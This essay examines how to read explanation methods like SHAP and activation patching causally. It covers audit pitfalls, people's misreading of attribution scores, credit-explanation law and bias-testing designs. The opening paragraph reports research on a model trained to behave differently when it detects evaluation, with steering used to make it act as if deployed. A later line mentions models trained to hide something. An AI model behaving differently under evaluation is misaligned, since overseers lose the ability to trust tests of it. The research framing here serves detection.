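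One reply is to test steering on a model whose behaviour researchers already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* does this with a model trained to write Python type hints, a kind of code annotation, only when under evaluation. Adding a steering vector made the model act as if it were in deployment. This shows that steering can work, at least for a habit the researchers had trained into the model.

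### Backups and idle pathways

An ablation can also miss a part that the model uses, as in Jiang's example of a value stored twice. Suppose two units both hold income and the score is minus the larger of the two. Setting either unit to zero then leaves the score unchanged. Real networks also compensate after an edit. Yavuz cites Wang and colleagues, who found backup components that take over when researchers disable the main ones, and McGrath and colleagues, who called a similar response in later layers the Hydra effect.

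The usual remedy is to edit several parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, but a hundred neurons have more than 10³⁰. Patching can sometimes reveal a backup more easily. In the example with two copies of income, changing either copy from 3 to 5 lowers the score from −3 to −5. But for an applicant with an income of 5, changing one copy to 3 has no effect, so the result depends on which applicant the auditor starts with.

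The opposite mistake is to find an effect that runs through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. Suppose the lender's network has a third unit that is 0 for every applicant, and the score is

f = −1 × (unit 1) + 0 × (unit 2) + 4 × (unit 3)

An auditor looking for employment gaps might pick a direction that mixes units 2 and 3 equally. This direction detects gaps perfectly, because unit 2 holds the employment record and unit 3 is the same for every applicant. The auditor then patches the reading from an applicant without a gap into an applicant with one. Because the direction mixes the units equally, this edit lowers both by 0.5. The change in unit 2 doesn't affect the score, but lowering unit 3 from 0 to −0.5 reduces the score from −3 to −5.

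This is exactly the score of an applicant without a gap, so the experiment seems to prove that the network reads the employment record from that direction, even though the difference between real applicants comes entirely from income. Patching unit 2 and unit 3 separately exposes the error, since neither edit changes the score. Checking the range of the edited values would also expose it, because unit 3 is never −0.5 for a real applicant. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which directions are idle, and an auditor who searches for the direction with the biggest effect may well find a mixture of this kind.

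### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a well-controlled edit may identify only one of several sets of parts that produce the same effect. Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. The probability of "Scar" was 24% after this edit and 91% when 18 random neurons were removed instead. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether removing other neurons could produce it.

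The study used questions that a model must answer in two steps, such as identifying Simba as the main character before reaching Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone. In three small models, this changed the preferred answer to the intermediate one (Simba) for 28 of 32 questions, while patching random neurons never did. Part of the effect was general disruption, since values from an unrelated question also removed most of the margin in favour of the right answer, though the estimates were imprecise.

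Few cases needed all 12 neurons. The smallest set that changed the answer from Scar to Simba had 4 neurons in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. For 17 of the 28 questions, two sets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, so two auditors could report different sets and both be right about the effect.

Separate sets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a small margin and for 4 of 13 with a large one. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test. If it holds, close decisions will be especially hard to trace to one set of neurons.

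Small networks allow a more complete search for circuits, the sets of connections that supposedly carry out a task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks trained on toy tasks and found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour without error. Some circuits also fitted several interpretations, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem seems to persist in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

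Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how this could affect an audit. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Mahale searched for the responsible circuit in GPT-2 Small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The combinations varied the ablation method, the scoring method and the limit on circuit size. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers performed the task and how widely the computation was spread.

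| Comparison | Pairs of statements that differ |
|---|---|
| Any two combinations of settings | 73.2% |
| Same method of scoring circuits | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, statement names only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, statement names only the layers | 38.2% |

The most common statement, with 41.1% of the results, was that the behaviour is in early layers. The next, with 28.5%, was that it is in late layers. Mahale argues that such a statement is fit for an audit only if at least 80% of reasonable analyses agree on it. In the last two rows, the method's circuits disagree less often than random ones, which shows that the method does find something real.

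One objection is that different circuits may be versions of one mechanism, just as different biological structures can perform the same function. Mahale replies that the circuits also behaved differently, with agreement of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But about a third of the circuits contained only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small may leave out much of the mechanism. Auditors might disagree less if they agreed in advance to reject such small circuits, although the 10-connection circuits still led to different statements in 45% of pairs. The study covers one small model and one task.

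Sampling error is a separate problem. Mahale cites work by Méloux and colleagues that treats a circuit as a statistical estimate, which can change with the data used to find it. In Mahale's study, using the same sample of prompts reduced disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, so the choice of settings mattered far more. Sampling mattered more in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study. When they tested SHAP on 20 randomly chosen features for the logistic probe, the correlation with the size of the effect was −0.08. The average over ten such draws was 0.26, so a single draw could have led them to report that the scores were useless.

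Stricter tests can eliminate some explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Interchange interventions swap activations between inputs that differ and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. If unit 1 holds income, swapping its value between two applicants with equal incomes should leave both scores unchanged, and swapping it between applicants with incomes of 3 and 5 should exchange their scores. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains only 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

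More than one explanation can pass these tests. In the network with two copies of income, a hypothesis about either copy alone can predict some swaps correctly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* proposes the stronger requirement that an explanation account for every internal state and justify by experiment whatever it leaves out. The auditor would then have to test the second copy, but the work grows with the size of the model.

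An auditor can also claim only that patching certain neurons changes the answer to a particular question, rather than that the model stores the answer in those neurons. The narrower claim remains true even if patching other neurons has the same effect, which could make the broader claim false.

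## Do overseers read the scores as causes, and do the rules invite it?

A true and carefully limited claim about a model can still mislead readers who take it for a claim about something else. Several studies show that members of the public make this mistake with explanations of AI predictions. There is much less evidence about professionals, and none of the studies below tested regulators or auditors.

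### Advice from a salary predictor

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. In the story, an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation for each of nine features, which described a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

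Participants rated whether people with each feature tend to earn more, which is a question about prediction, and how confident they were in that answer. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature in the hope of earning more, which depends on a causal belief. The features ranged from plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree, to likely consequences of one, such as renting a penthouse.

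In the first experiment, with 93 people, the explanations made participants more willing to recommend action. They had no detectable effect on the prediction ratings, compared with a group that saw only the AI system's prediction. They also made no significant difference to recommendations about the degree or the sector Tom worked in, which were already strong.

In the loan example's terms, each explanation described a direct effect on the score, but participants treated it as evidence of an effect on the outcome, Tom's real salary.

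A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same pattern and tested a remedy. Half the participants read a note saying that correlation does not show causation. For those who saw the AI system, the note said that such systems learn correlations, so the factors they use may not cause higher salaries. Among participants who read the note, those who saw the explanations were about as willing to recommend action as those who saw only the prediction.

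The effect was small. In the first experiment, the group a person was in accounted for about 3% of the variation, and Tešić and Hahn say the experiment had too few participants. The warning was also unusually prominent. It had a page to itself and appeared again before the questions, so a line of small print under a chart would probably be less effective.

### Filling the gaps in an attribution score

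Tom's advisers saw sentences rather than attribution scores. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, showed mock-ups of both, along with other kinds of explanation, to 32 people in the Vancouver area with no technical knowledge of AI. Some participants assumed that attribution scores were causal, usually when they wanted to improve the predicted result.

One participant saw that body weight ranked above exercise in the scores for a diabetes predictor, and planned to change what they ate instead of going to the gym every day. Another saw a high score for blood sugar and a lower one for calories, and said "I would rather just focus on blood sugar". But exercise affects body weight, and eating affects blood sugar. Both people treated a mediator as an alternative to one of its own causes, so they underrated the cause. The study doesn't report how many participants made this mistake.

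Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied what people do when an explanation lacks the information they want. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw a chart of SHAP scores for one applicant and answered four questions:

- Which features had the biggest impact?
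- Did a given feature help or hurt the applicant?
- Would the score rise or fall if that feature increased?
- What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50?

Participants generally read the chart correctly, but it contains only enough information to answer the first two questions. Four of the nine still used a feature's SHAP score to infer what changing that feature would do. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and the applicant should raise them. Similar reasoning would suggest raising x in the hump-shaped model at x = 8, where the score is +8, but raising x there lowers the output.

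Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because people can interpret them correctly only if they know details that the explanations don't show. Readers who lack those details make their own assumptions about how the method works, usually without noticing.

Giving people more explanations did not reliably help. The nine participants later saw the SHAP chart beside a counterfactual explanation and a set of curves, each showing how the model's output would change if one of the applicant's features varied and the others stayed fixed. Together, the three explanations could answer all four questions, but participants tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. When another chart seemed to agree with a mistaken reading, they took this as confirmation.

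Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person studied either SHAP charts or curves and then answered ten questions about new applicants. Six of the ten could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". Two groups had practised beforehand with a chatbot, but nobody could use it during the test.

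| Help before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, SHAP | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short note on what the explanation shows | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that explains the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also offers a more suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for people who saw SHAP charts and used the fuller chatbot. It would have fallen if the chatbot users had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study.

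Because all the questions were about the model, the results show that people misjudge what a SHAP score reveals about the model's behaviour, but not whether they also mistake it for an effect in the world. People whose chatbot only explained the limits of SHAP rated the charts as less detailed than people with no chatbot did, which suggests why a company might prefer to leave out warnings.

### Confidence without accuracy

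*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases such as card payments and loan applications were risky. Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. The participants made 3,735 decisions. They always saw the model's risk score, and for most decisions they also saw a chart of Shapley values in one of eight versions.

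No version reliably made decisions more accurate than the risk score alone, but three made people more confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating rose by 58% with the conditional version and by 49% with a version that replaces unknown inputs with their averages. They rose by 55% with a counterfactual version, which fills in unknown inputs from an altered case that gets a different prediction. The marginal version raised the odds by 11%, which could be chance.

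The conditional version raised confidence the most, but it does not reliably show which inputs the model uses. As the loan example showed, it can assign a nonzero score to an input that the model does not use.

The accuracy estimates are imprecise. With the most successful version, the odds of a correct decision were 19% higher, but the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Five professionals are too few to show whether experts respond differently. The study did not ask participants what they thought the scores meant, so it cannot show whether they became more confident because they read the scores as causes.

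| Study | Participants | Evidence of causal misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Tešić and Hahn | 93 and 271 laypeople | More willingness to act on features that are unlikely to be causes |
| Jin and colleagues | 32 laypeople | Some planned health changes from attribution scores |
| Xuan and colleagues | 9 and 316 laypeople | Many inferred effects on the model's output that the scores do not show |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | 32 others and 5 professional fraud analysts | Not tested |

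Training in data science does not seem to prevent mistakes. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. They also cite Collaris and colleagues, who found that practitioners' expectations of attribution scores did not always match the methods' assumptions.

### Misreadings in published research

Academic papers show how researchers interpret the scores. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) screened more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME to find 150 that used one of the tools. In 42% of these, the researchers clearly drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, and another 15% used ambiguous language. One paper used SHAP to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

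Leading journals did not filter out the problem. They published 76% of the papers with clear misuse, and 73% of the whole sample.

For the 42% figure, Ragodos and colleagues asked whether a paper used the scores to describe marginal effects, meaning how the outcome differs when a feature differs. They point out that such effects are descriptive and become causal only under further assumptions, so the figure doesn't count causal claims. Some papers went further and told policymakers which features to increase.

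To show how wrong such conclusions can be, Ragodos and colleagues simulated loan approvals from a known linear formula and trained a neural network that predicted them correctly 86% of the time. They computed SHAP scores for one applicant. Late payments ranked as the most important feature, although credit score has the largest weight in the formula. Being married received a negative score, although the formula slightly favours married applicants.

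John's lack of late payments at least partly explains their ranking. The average applicant had about 12, and a SHAP score depends on the distance from that average as well as on the feature's weight. The score can fairly describe John's prediction and still mislead a reader who wants to know what matters most for approval in general. The score for marriage is harder to defend, because the network had probably learned a relationship that the formula does not contain.

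Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, explicitly link such misreadings to the Table 2 fallacy. Their co-author Maarten van Smeden had also co-written the open letter about OpenSAFELY. The team simulated 20,000 hospital inpatients and trained a model to diagnose kidney disease. The model predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but its SHAP scores would mislead anyone looking for causes.

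| Input | Role in the simulation | SHAP result | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure | Least important input | Smoking does little harm |
| Age | Raises the risk of kidney disease and of going to hospital | Older patients get lower predicted risks | Age protects the kidneys |
| Insulin prescription | Has no effect, but diabetes leads to both insulin treatment and kidney disease | Most important input | Patients should stop taking insulin |

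Smoking scores low because the model also receives blood pressure, a mediator. The age result comes from a collider, because both age and kidney disease put people in hospital and the data include only hospital patients. Diabetes, which the model does not receive, confounds the result for insulin. Carriero and colleagues argue from this simulation and did not survey published papers, so their work shows how the errors arise but not how often doctors or researchers make them.

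### The case for leaving a model unexplained

The result for age is correct for the patients the model was built for, because in this simulation younger hospital patients are more likely than older ones to have kidney disease. But a doctor who knows that kidney disease becomes more common with age might see the explanation and reject a model that works well.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that explanations can do harm because readers find it difficult not to interpret them causally. They may then trust a model because its explanation matches what they already believe, or dismiss a good one because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. The paper would base trust on validation, which tests a model's predictions on new patients, and on impact studies, which test whether using the model helps doctors and patients make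 decisions.

The fraud study gives this view some support, since explanations there increased confidence without clearly improving accuracy. A doctor would also have learned more about the kidney model's reliability from good validation results than from its SHAP chart.

However, validation can miss faults that an explanation might reveal. The kidney model would pass a test on new hospital patients but could fail in a general practice, where older people have the higher risk. A developer who noticed the odd result for age would have a reason to check. A lender's model can predict defaults accurately while relying on an input that the law forbids.

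The argument is therefore stronger against showing scores to patients and busy doctors than against letting auditors use them to decide what to test. Ragodos and colleagues similarly think researchers can use scores to suggest hypotheses about the data but should not use scores to confirm them.

### What the law asks lenders to explain

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The official commentary on the rules says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short.

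This calls for a claim about the direct effect on the score. One method the commentary accepts is to list the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average for all applicants. For the loan applicant with an employment gap, income comes first, at 1.6 points worse than average, and the gap comes second, at 0.4 points worse. These differences equal the marginal Shapley values.

The conditional version would be risky for these notices, because it could lead the lender to list a factor it never scored.

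Applicants may well read the reasons as showing how to get approved, although the rule does not require the reasons to show this. The SHAP lists that Cheon and colleagues tested often contained no feature whose change alone could get an applicant approved.

The duty to give reasons comes from an Act of Congress, so changes to supervisory guidance do not remove it. In April 2026, the US banking agencies withdrew several documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

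The leading European case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer a poor credit risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such automated decisions.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against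 the person's.

Suppose the lender in the loan example approves anyone with a score of −4 or lower. The applicant with a gap and an income of 30,000 has a score of −2.5. The lender could truthfully say that an income of 45,000 would have led to approval, and that deleting the gap from the application would not have changed the decision, because the score would have fallen only to −3.

Both statements describe direct effects, and the one about the gap could easily mislead the applicant. Without the gap, the applicant would have earned 50,000 and scored −5, and the lender would have approved the loan. The gap did cause the denial, but mostly by reducing the applicant's income.

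The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, the format that made Tom's advisers more willing to recommend changes unlikely to help. A company that uses this format could add a warning like the one Tešić and Hahn tested.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people affected by certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain clearly the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

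An explanation of the system's role in a decision has to cover how its score affected that decision. A list of attribution scores leaves this out because it covers only what moved the system's score. The score determines the outcome if a loan officer refuses everyone who scores above −4, but it has less influence if the officer often overrules it.

The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Article 86 depends on that definition, so a delay could leave the right it grants with little practical effect even after August 2026.

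| Rule | Kind of claim it calls for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US reasons for refusing credit | Direct effect on the score | In force |
| EU Court of Justice, C-203/22 | Direct effect on the score, and whether it would have changed the result | Binding on national courts since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Direct effect on the score, and the effect of the score on the decision | Starting date of 2 August 2026, but in doubt because of the plan to delay the high-risk rules |

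None of these rules requires an explanation of what makes people default or what information a model holds in its activations. They also don't clearly require the total effect of an applicant's circumstances, though applicants often want to know it. They do require direct effects, which are causal claims about the lender's model that the lender can check by rerunning it with different inputs. A notice that complies with the law can still encourage people to read these effects as advice about the world, though the law does not endorse that reading.

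### What financial supervisors say about SHAP and LIME

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) review what financial supervisors expect in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper. They find that only a few national authorities have issued guidance on managing model risk, and that much of it does not mention explainability directly. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors is more specific, suggesting that insurers might use complex AI systems provided they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognize the tools' limits. If those limits are serious and the risks are high, it says insurers could consider a simpler model.

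The same association gives an example of how an insurer could use SHAP to explain a price: "Your premium was influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)". This wording invites a causal misreading. Suppose the average premium is £500 and one driver pays £700. If SHAP attributes £80 of the £200 difference to driving history, the insurer could call this a 40% impact. The driver might conclude that a clean record would cut the premium by 40%, or £280. A clean record wouldn't necessarily save even £80, because SHAP calculates that figure relative to the average driver, who may not have a clean record.

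Percentages also work badly when some scores are positive and others negative. In the fertility example, embryo quality added 15 points to a patient's predicted chance and age subtracted 5, for a total of 10. By the same arithmetic, embryo quality had an impact of 15 divided by 10, or 150%.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of explanation tools, but reading a correct score as a causal effect is not among them. Explanations may be inaccurate, change sharply after small changes in the data, or not hold for a wider population. There is also no agreed standard for judging whether they are correct, and misleading ones can look plausible. The warning about plausible explanations comes closest, but the work they cite for it concerns models that someone has manipulated to produce misleading explanations.

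Even specialists can describe the tools wrongly. The paper says LIME gives higher weights to risk factors that produce results more similar to the original case. LIME actually applies those weights to the altered copies of the applicant's file, and a risk factor that hardly changes the output gets a coefficient close to zero.

Some of the paper's proposals conflict with the experiments on readers. It suggests that a single method may not be informative enough for complex models, so supervisors might require several. But Xuan and colleagues' participants often misread one explanation even when they had two others beside it. The paper also says counterfactual explanations may suit ordinary customers better than technical ones. Counterfactuals are easy to understand, but Tešić and Hahn's results suggest that they need a warning.

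Another proposal, closer to the case for unexplained models, is that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of their standards for explanation if it clearly performs better than simpler ones. The firm would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shutoffs for extreme conditions. If a bank uses such a model to calculate its required capital, supervisors could limit the model to certain kinds of risk or set a stricter minimum for the result.

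The US guidance the paper reviewed is no longer current. In one of the documents, a 2021 handbook, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to determine whether a model's explainability was appropriate to its use. Orrick lists the handbook's booklet on model risk among the documents withdrawn in April 2026.

The replacement guidance names interpretability measures as one way to assess a model's design. The Federal Reserve says it will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that the guidance still covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, which would include most credit scoring.

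The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation says that non-compliance with the revised guidance on model risk management "will not result in supervisory criticism" (Reg Report, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). A US bank that misreads its SHAP scores therefore faces less risk from this guidance than from the credit laws, which still require its stated reasons to be accurate.

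Cickovic and Serafino work in the Bank of England division that reviews models, though their blog post gives their own views, not the Bank's policy. Because correlated inputs distorted the rankings in their simulations, they suggest grouping related inputs, such as those describing credit behaviour, and reporting one score per group. They also doubt that conditional or causal versions of SHAP are practical for routine use, because both take a lot of computation and the causal version needs a graph that few projects have. As an alternative to attribution scores, they propose changing the inputs in a planned way and observing how the output responds, which would measure the direct effects that matter under the credit laws.

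## What must an audit do to support a causal claim?

An auditor who changes one input and reruns the model has good evidence that the input directly affects the score. Claims about an applicant's circumstances, about default or about a model's activations need other evidence, and all require assumptions.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumptions that remain | Wording an auditor may use |
|---|---|---|---|
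| Direct effect on the score | Two runs of the model that differ in one input | The lender uses this version of the model, and the test cases resemble the ones that matter | "With income kept at 30,000, deleting the gap lowers the risk score by 0.5." |
| Total effect on the score | Runs of the model, plus an estimate of how the circumstance changes the other inputs | The causal diagram is right, and no unmeasured cause distorts the estimate | "If gaps explain the whole income difference, this gap raised the score by 2.5." |
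| Effect on the outcome | A randomised trial, or an observational study designed for that one effect | A trial's result carries over to other borrowers; an observational study also needs a correct diagram | "Borrowers randomly offered help finding work defaulted less often." |
| Internal use | An edit to the activations that changes the output, with realistic values and controls | The edit did not open a pathway that is normally idle | "Giving unit 1 the value from an applicant without a gap lowered the score by 2." |

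### The loan example as an audit

The applicant has an employment gap, an income of 30,000 and a risk score of −2.5. The auditor deletes the gap and leaves the income alone:

f(1, 3) − f(0, 3) = −2.5 − (−3) = 0.5

This is the direct effect.

For the total effect, the auditor also has to enter the income the applicant would have had without the gap. Applicants without gaps earn 50,000, which gives

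f(1, 3) − f(0, 5) = −2.5 − (−5) = 2.5

The model cannot confirm that 50,000 is the right figure, because it comes from other people. Some of them may earn more for reasons unrelated to gaps. An illness, for example, can both interrupt a career and reduce later pay. If half of the income difference has such a cause, this applicant would have earned 40,000 without the gap, and the total effect is

f(1, 3) − f(0, 4) = −2.5 − (−4) = 1.5

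More generally, if a share s of the income difference has another cause, the total effect is 2.5 − 2s. The last column below uses the earlier rule that the lender approves scores of −4 or lower.

| Share of the income difference with another cause | Income without the gap | Score without the gap | Total effect | Approved without the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | −5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Half | 40,000 | −4 | 1.5 | Yes, just |
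| Three quarters | 35,000 | −3.5 | 1.0 | No |
| All | 30,000 | −3 | 0.5 | No |

The statement "the gap caused the refusal" is therefore true only if other causes explain no more than half of the income difference. The direct effect is 0.5 in every row.

### Querying the model directly

A specific question about one applicant may take only two queries. It is harder to show that a model ignores a feature over a whole range of values, because its output might jump somewhere between the values the auditor tried. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes. The auditor tries n random values in a range of width δ and concludes that the model responds to the feature if the output changes. Suppose the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, and never changes faster than L units for each unit of the feature. The auditor's chance of noticing is then at least

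1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that the auditor varies together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. An auditor therefore needs far fewer queries to answer a narrow question.

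Language models have no fixed list of inputs, and their answers can vary from run to run, so an auditor can edit the prompt and collect many answers to each version. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this process in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B was given a short piece of code and misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 answers. The code named its two parameters "max" and "min", although the largest number it could return was not the value of "max". After the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. A full investigation ran 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2.

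Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's activations, and none helped another AI model predict which edits would change the behaviour. One tool's output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide something, so they may still be useful for choosing what to edit. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured result of each edit, and warn that even a convincing written explanation may be partly wrong.

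### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor submits two versions of a file that differ in one factor. As *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains, the design supports a causal claim because everything else relevant to the job stays the same.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of job applications. The applications in a pair differed only in the name, which was typical of white Americans in one and Black Americans in the other. Pairs that got the same decision don't add to the gap between the two groups, so the analysis compares the rest. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced only the application with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. If names had no effect on average, each figure would be about 698. The difference of 510 pairs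 is 2.1% of all pairs.

The other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later, either showed no clear gap or favored Black-sounding names by up to 3.0 percentage points. An auditor therefore has to repeat the test whenever a company changes its model.

An average gap can also be much smaller than the share of decisions that changed. Llama 3.1 8B had the 3.0-point gap, but it treated the two applications differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Some of those differences favoured white-sounding names, and some may reflect a particular name rather than race. An applicant who contests a decision needs a test of their own file, because the average does not show how that file was treated.

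How an audit is built can affect its results as much as the names it uses. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. In the rankings, candidates listed first moved up by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic effect.

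When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them equal. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, and they usually recognised both kinds of comparison as fairness tests. These rankings could not reveal a preference, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on rankings of applications that differed in both name and quality.

They also found a mistake in their own audit. Rewording the instructions seemed to produce a racial gap of 0.32 points, but they had attached the two groups of names to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01. They recommend using several question formats, checking that every group received the same applications, and planting a bias of known size to see whether the audit detects it. Their audit measured a planted bias of 0.50 places as 0.48. It measured one of 0.10 as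 0.08 but could not distinguish that from zero, so it could also have missed a small real bias.

Names are only one signal of demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that dialect alone can affect a model's decisions and that résumés can reveal demographic identity after the names are removed. A model whose decisions don't change with the name could still respond to dialect or to other details in a résumé.

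### A diagram and a separate analysis for each effect

Paired tests hold the other inputs fixed, so they cannot measure a total effect. An auditor who wants to measure total effects needs a causal diagram and a separate analysis for each effect, as epidemiologists recommend for avoiding the Table 2 fallacy.

Suppose the auditor's diagram shows that illness leads to both gaps and lower pay. To estimate the effect of a gap on income, the auditor compares people with similar health. The lender may not record health, so this could require another dataset. If gaps lower income by 10,000 in that comparison, the auditor enters an income of 40,000 for the applicant without a gap and gets a total effect of 1.5. To estimate the total effect of illness, the auditor does not adjust for gaps or income, because illness affects the score through both. Automated methods such as Causal SHAP and FADO can suggest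 what to investigate, but they rely on their own assumptions.

Effects on the outcome are harder still to establish, because the auditor cannot repeat events with one factor changed. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares estimates from observational data with the results of an experiment on a new software feature. Careful methods matched the experiment for general device performance, but every method failed for the specific kind of performance the feature targeted, perhaps because of an unrecorded cause. An auditor who had validated a method on general performance would have been wrong to trust it for the targeted kind.

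### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn a result. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe a version that needs only a published confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The reader takes the end of the interval closest to no effect and asks whether unmeasured differences between the groups could be that large.

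In a study from the 1960s, heavy smokers died of lung cancer 9.17 times as often as similar non-smokers, with an interval from 5.04 to 18.28. An unmeasured cause could explain this away only if it made smokers about five times as likely to die of lung cancer even if they did not smoke. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Researchers later found such gene variants, but they multiply the odds of lung cancer by only 1.7.

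Even a large effect has to be judged against what the study left out. In 1976, a study co-written by the chemist Linus Pauling reported that cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than others, with an interval from 100 to 220 days. Randomised trials later found no benefit. The study had not adjusted for the stage of the disease, and there was evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier than the others.

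Zhang and Small also suggest using a measured factor to judge how much an unmeasured one could matter. In one study, women who had lost a sibling when young had 0.52 fewer years of education, but the study did not record whether the sibling had been disabled. Having a mother who gave birth as a teenager was associated with 0.23 fewer years. If a sibling's disability matters no more than that, it cannot explain the whole 0.52. The intervals around the two figures overlap slightly, which weakens the argument. The 0.23 figure is also a coefficient from the same regression, so readers who treat it as an effect risk committing the Table 2 fallacy.

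For the loan applicant, the total effect would be zero only if the gap had raised their income by 5,000, which would cancel the direct penalty of 0.5. The auditor can be fairly confident that the gap counted against the applicant, but less confident about how much.

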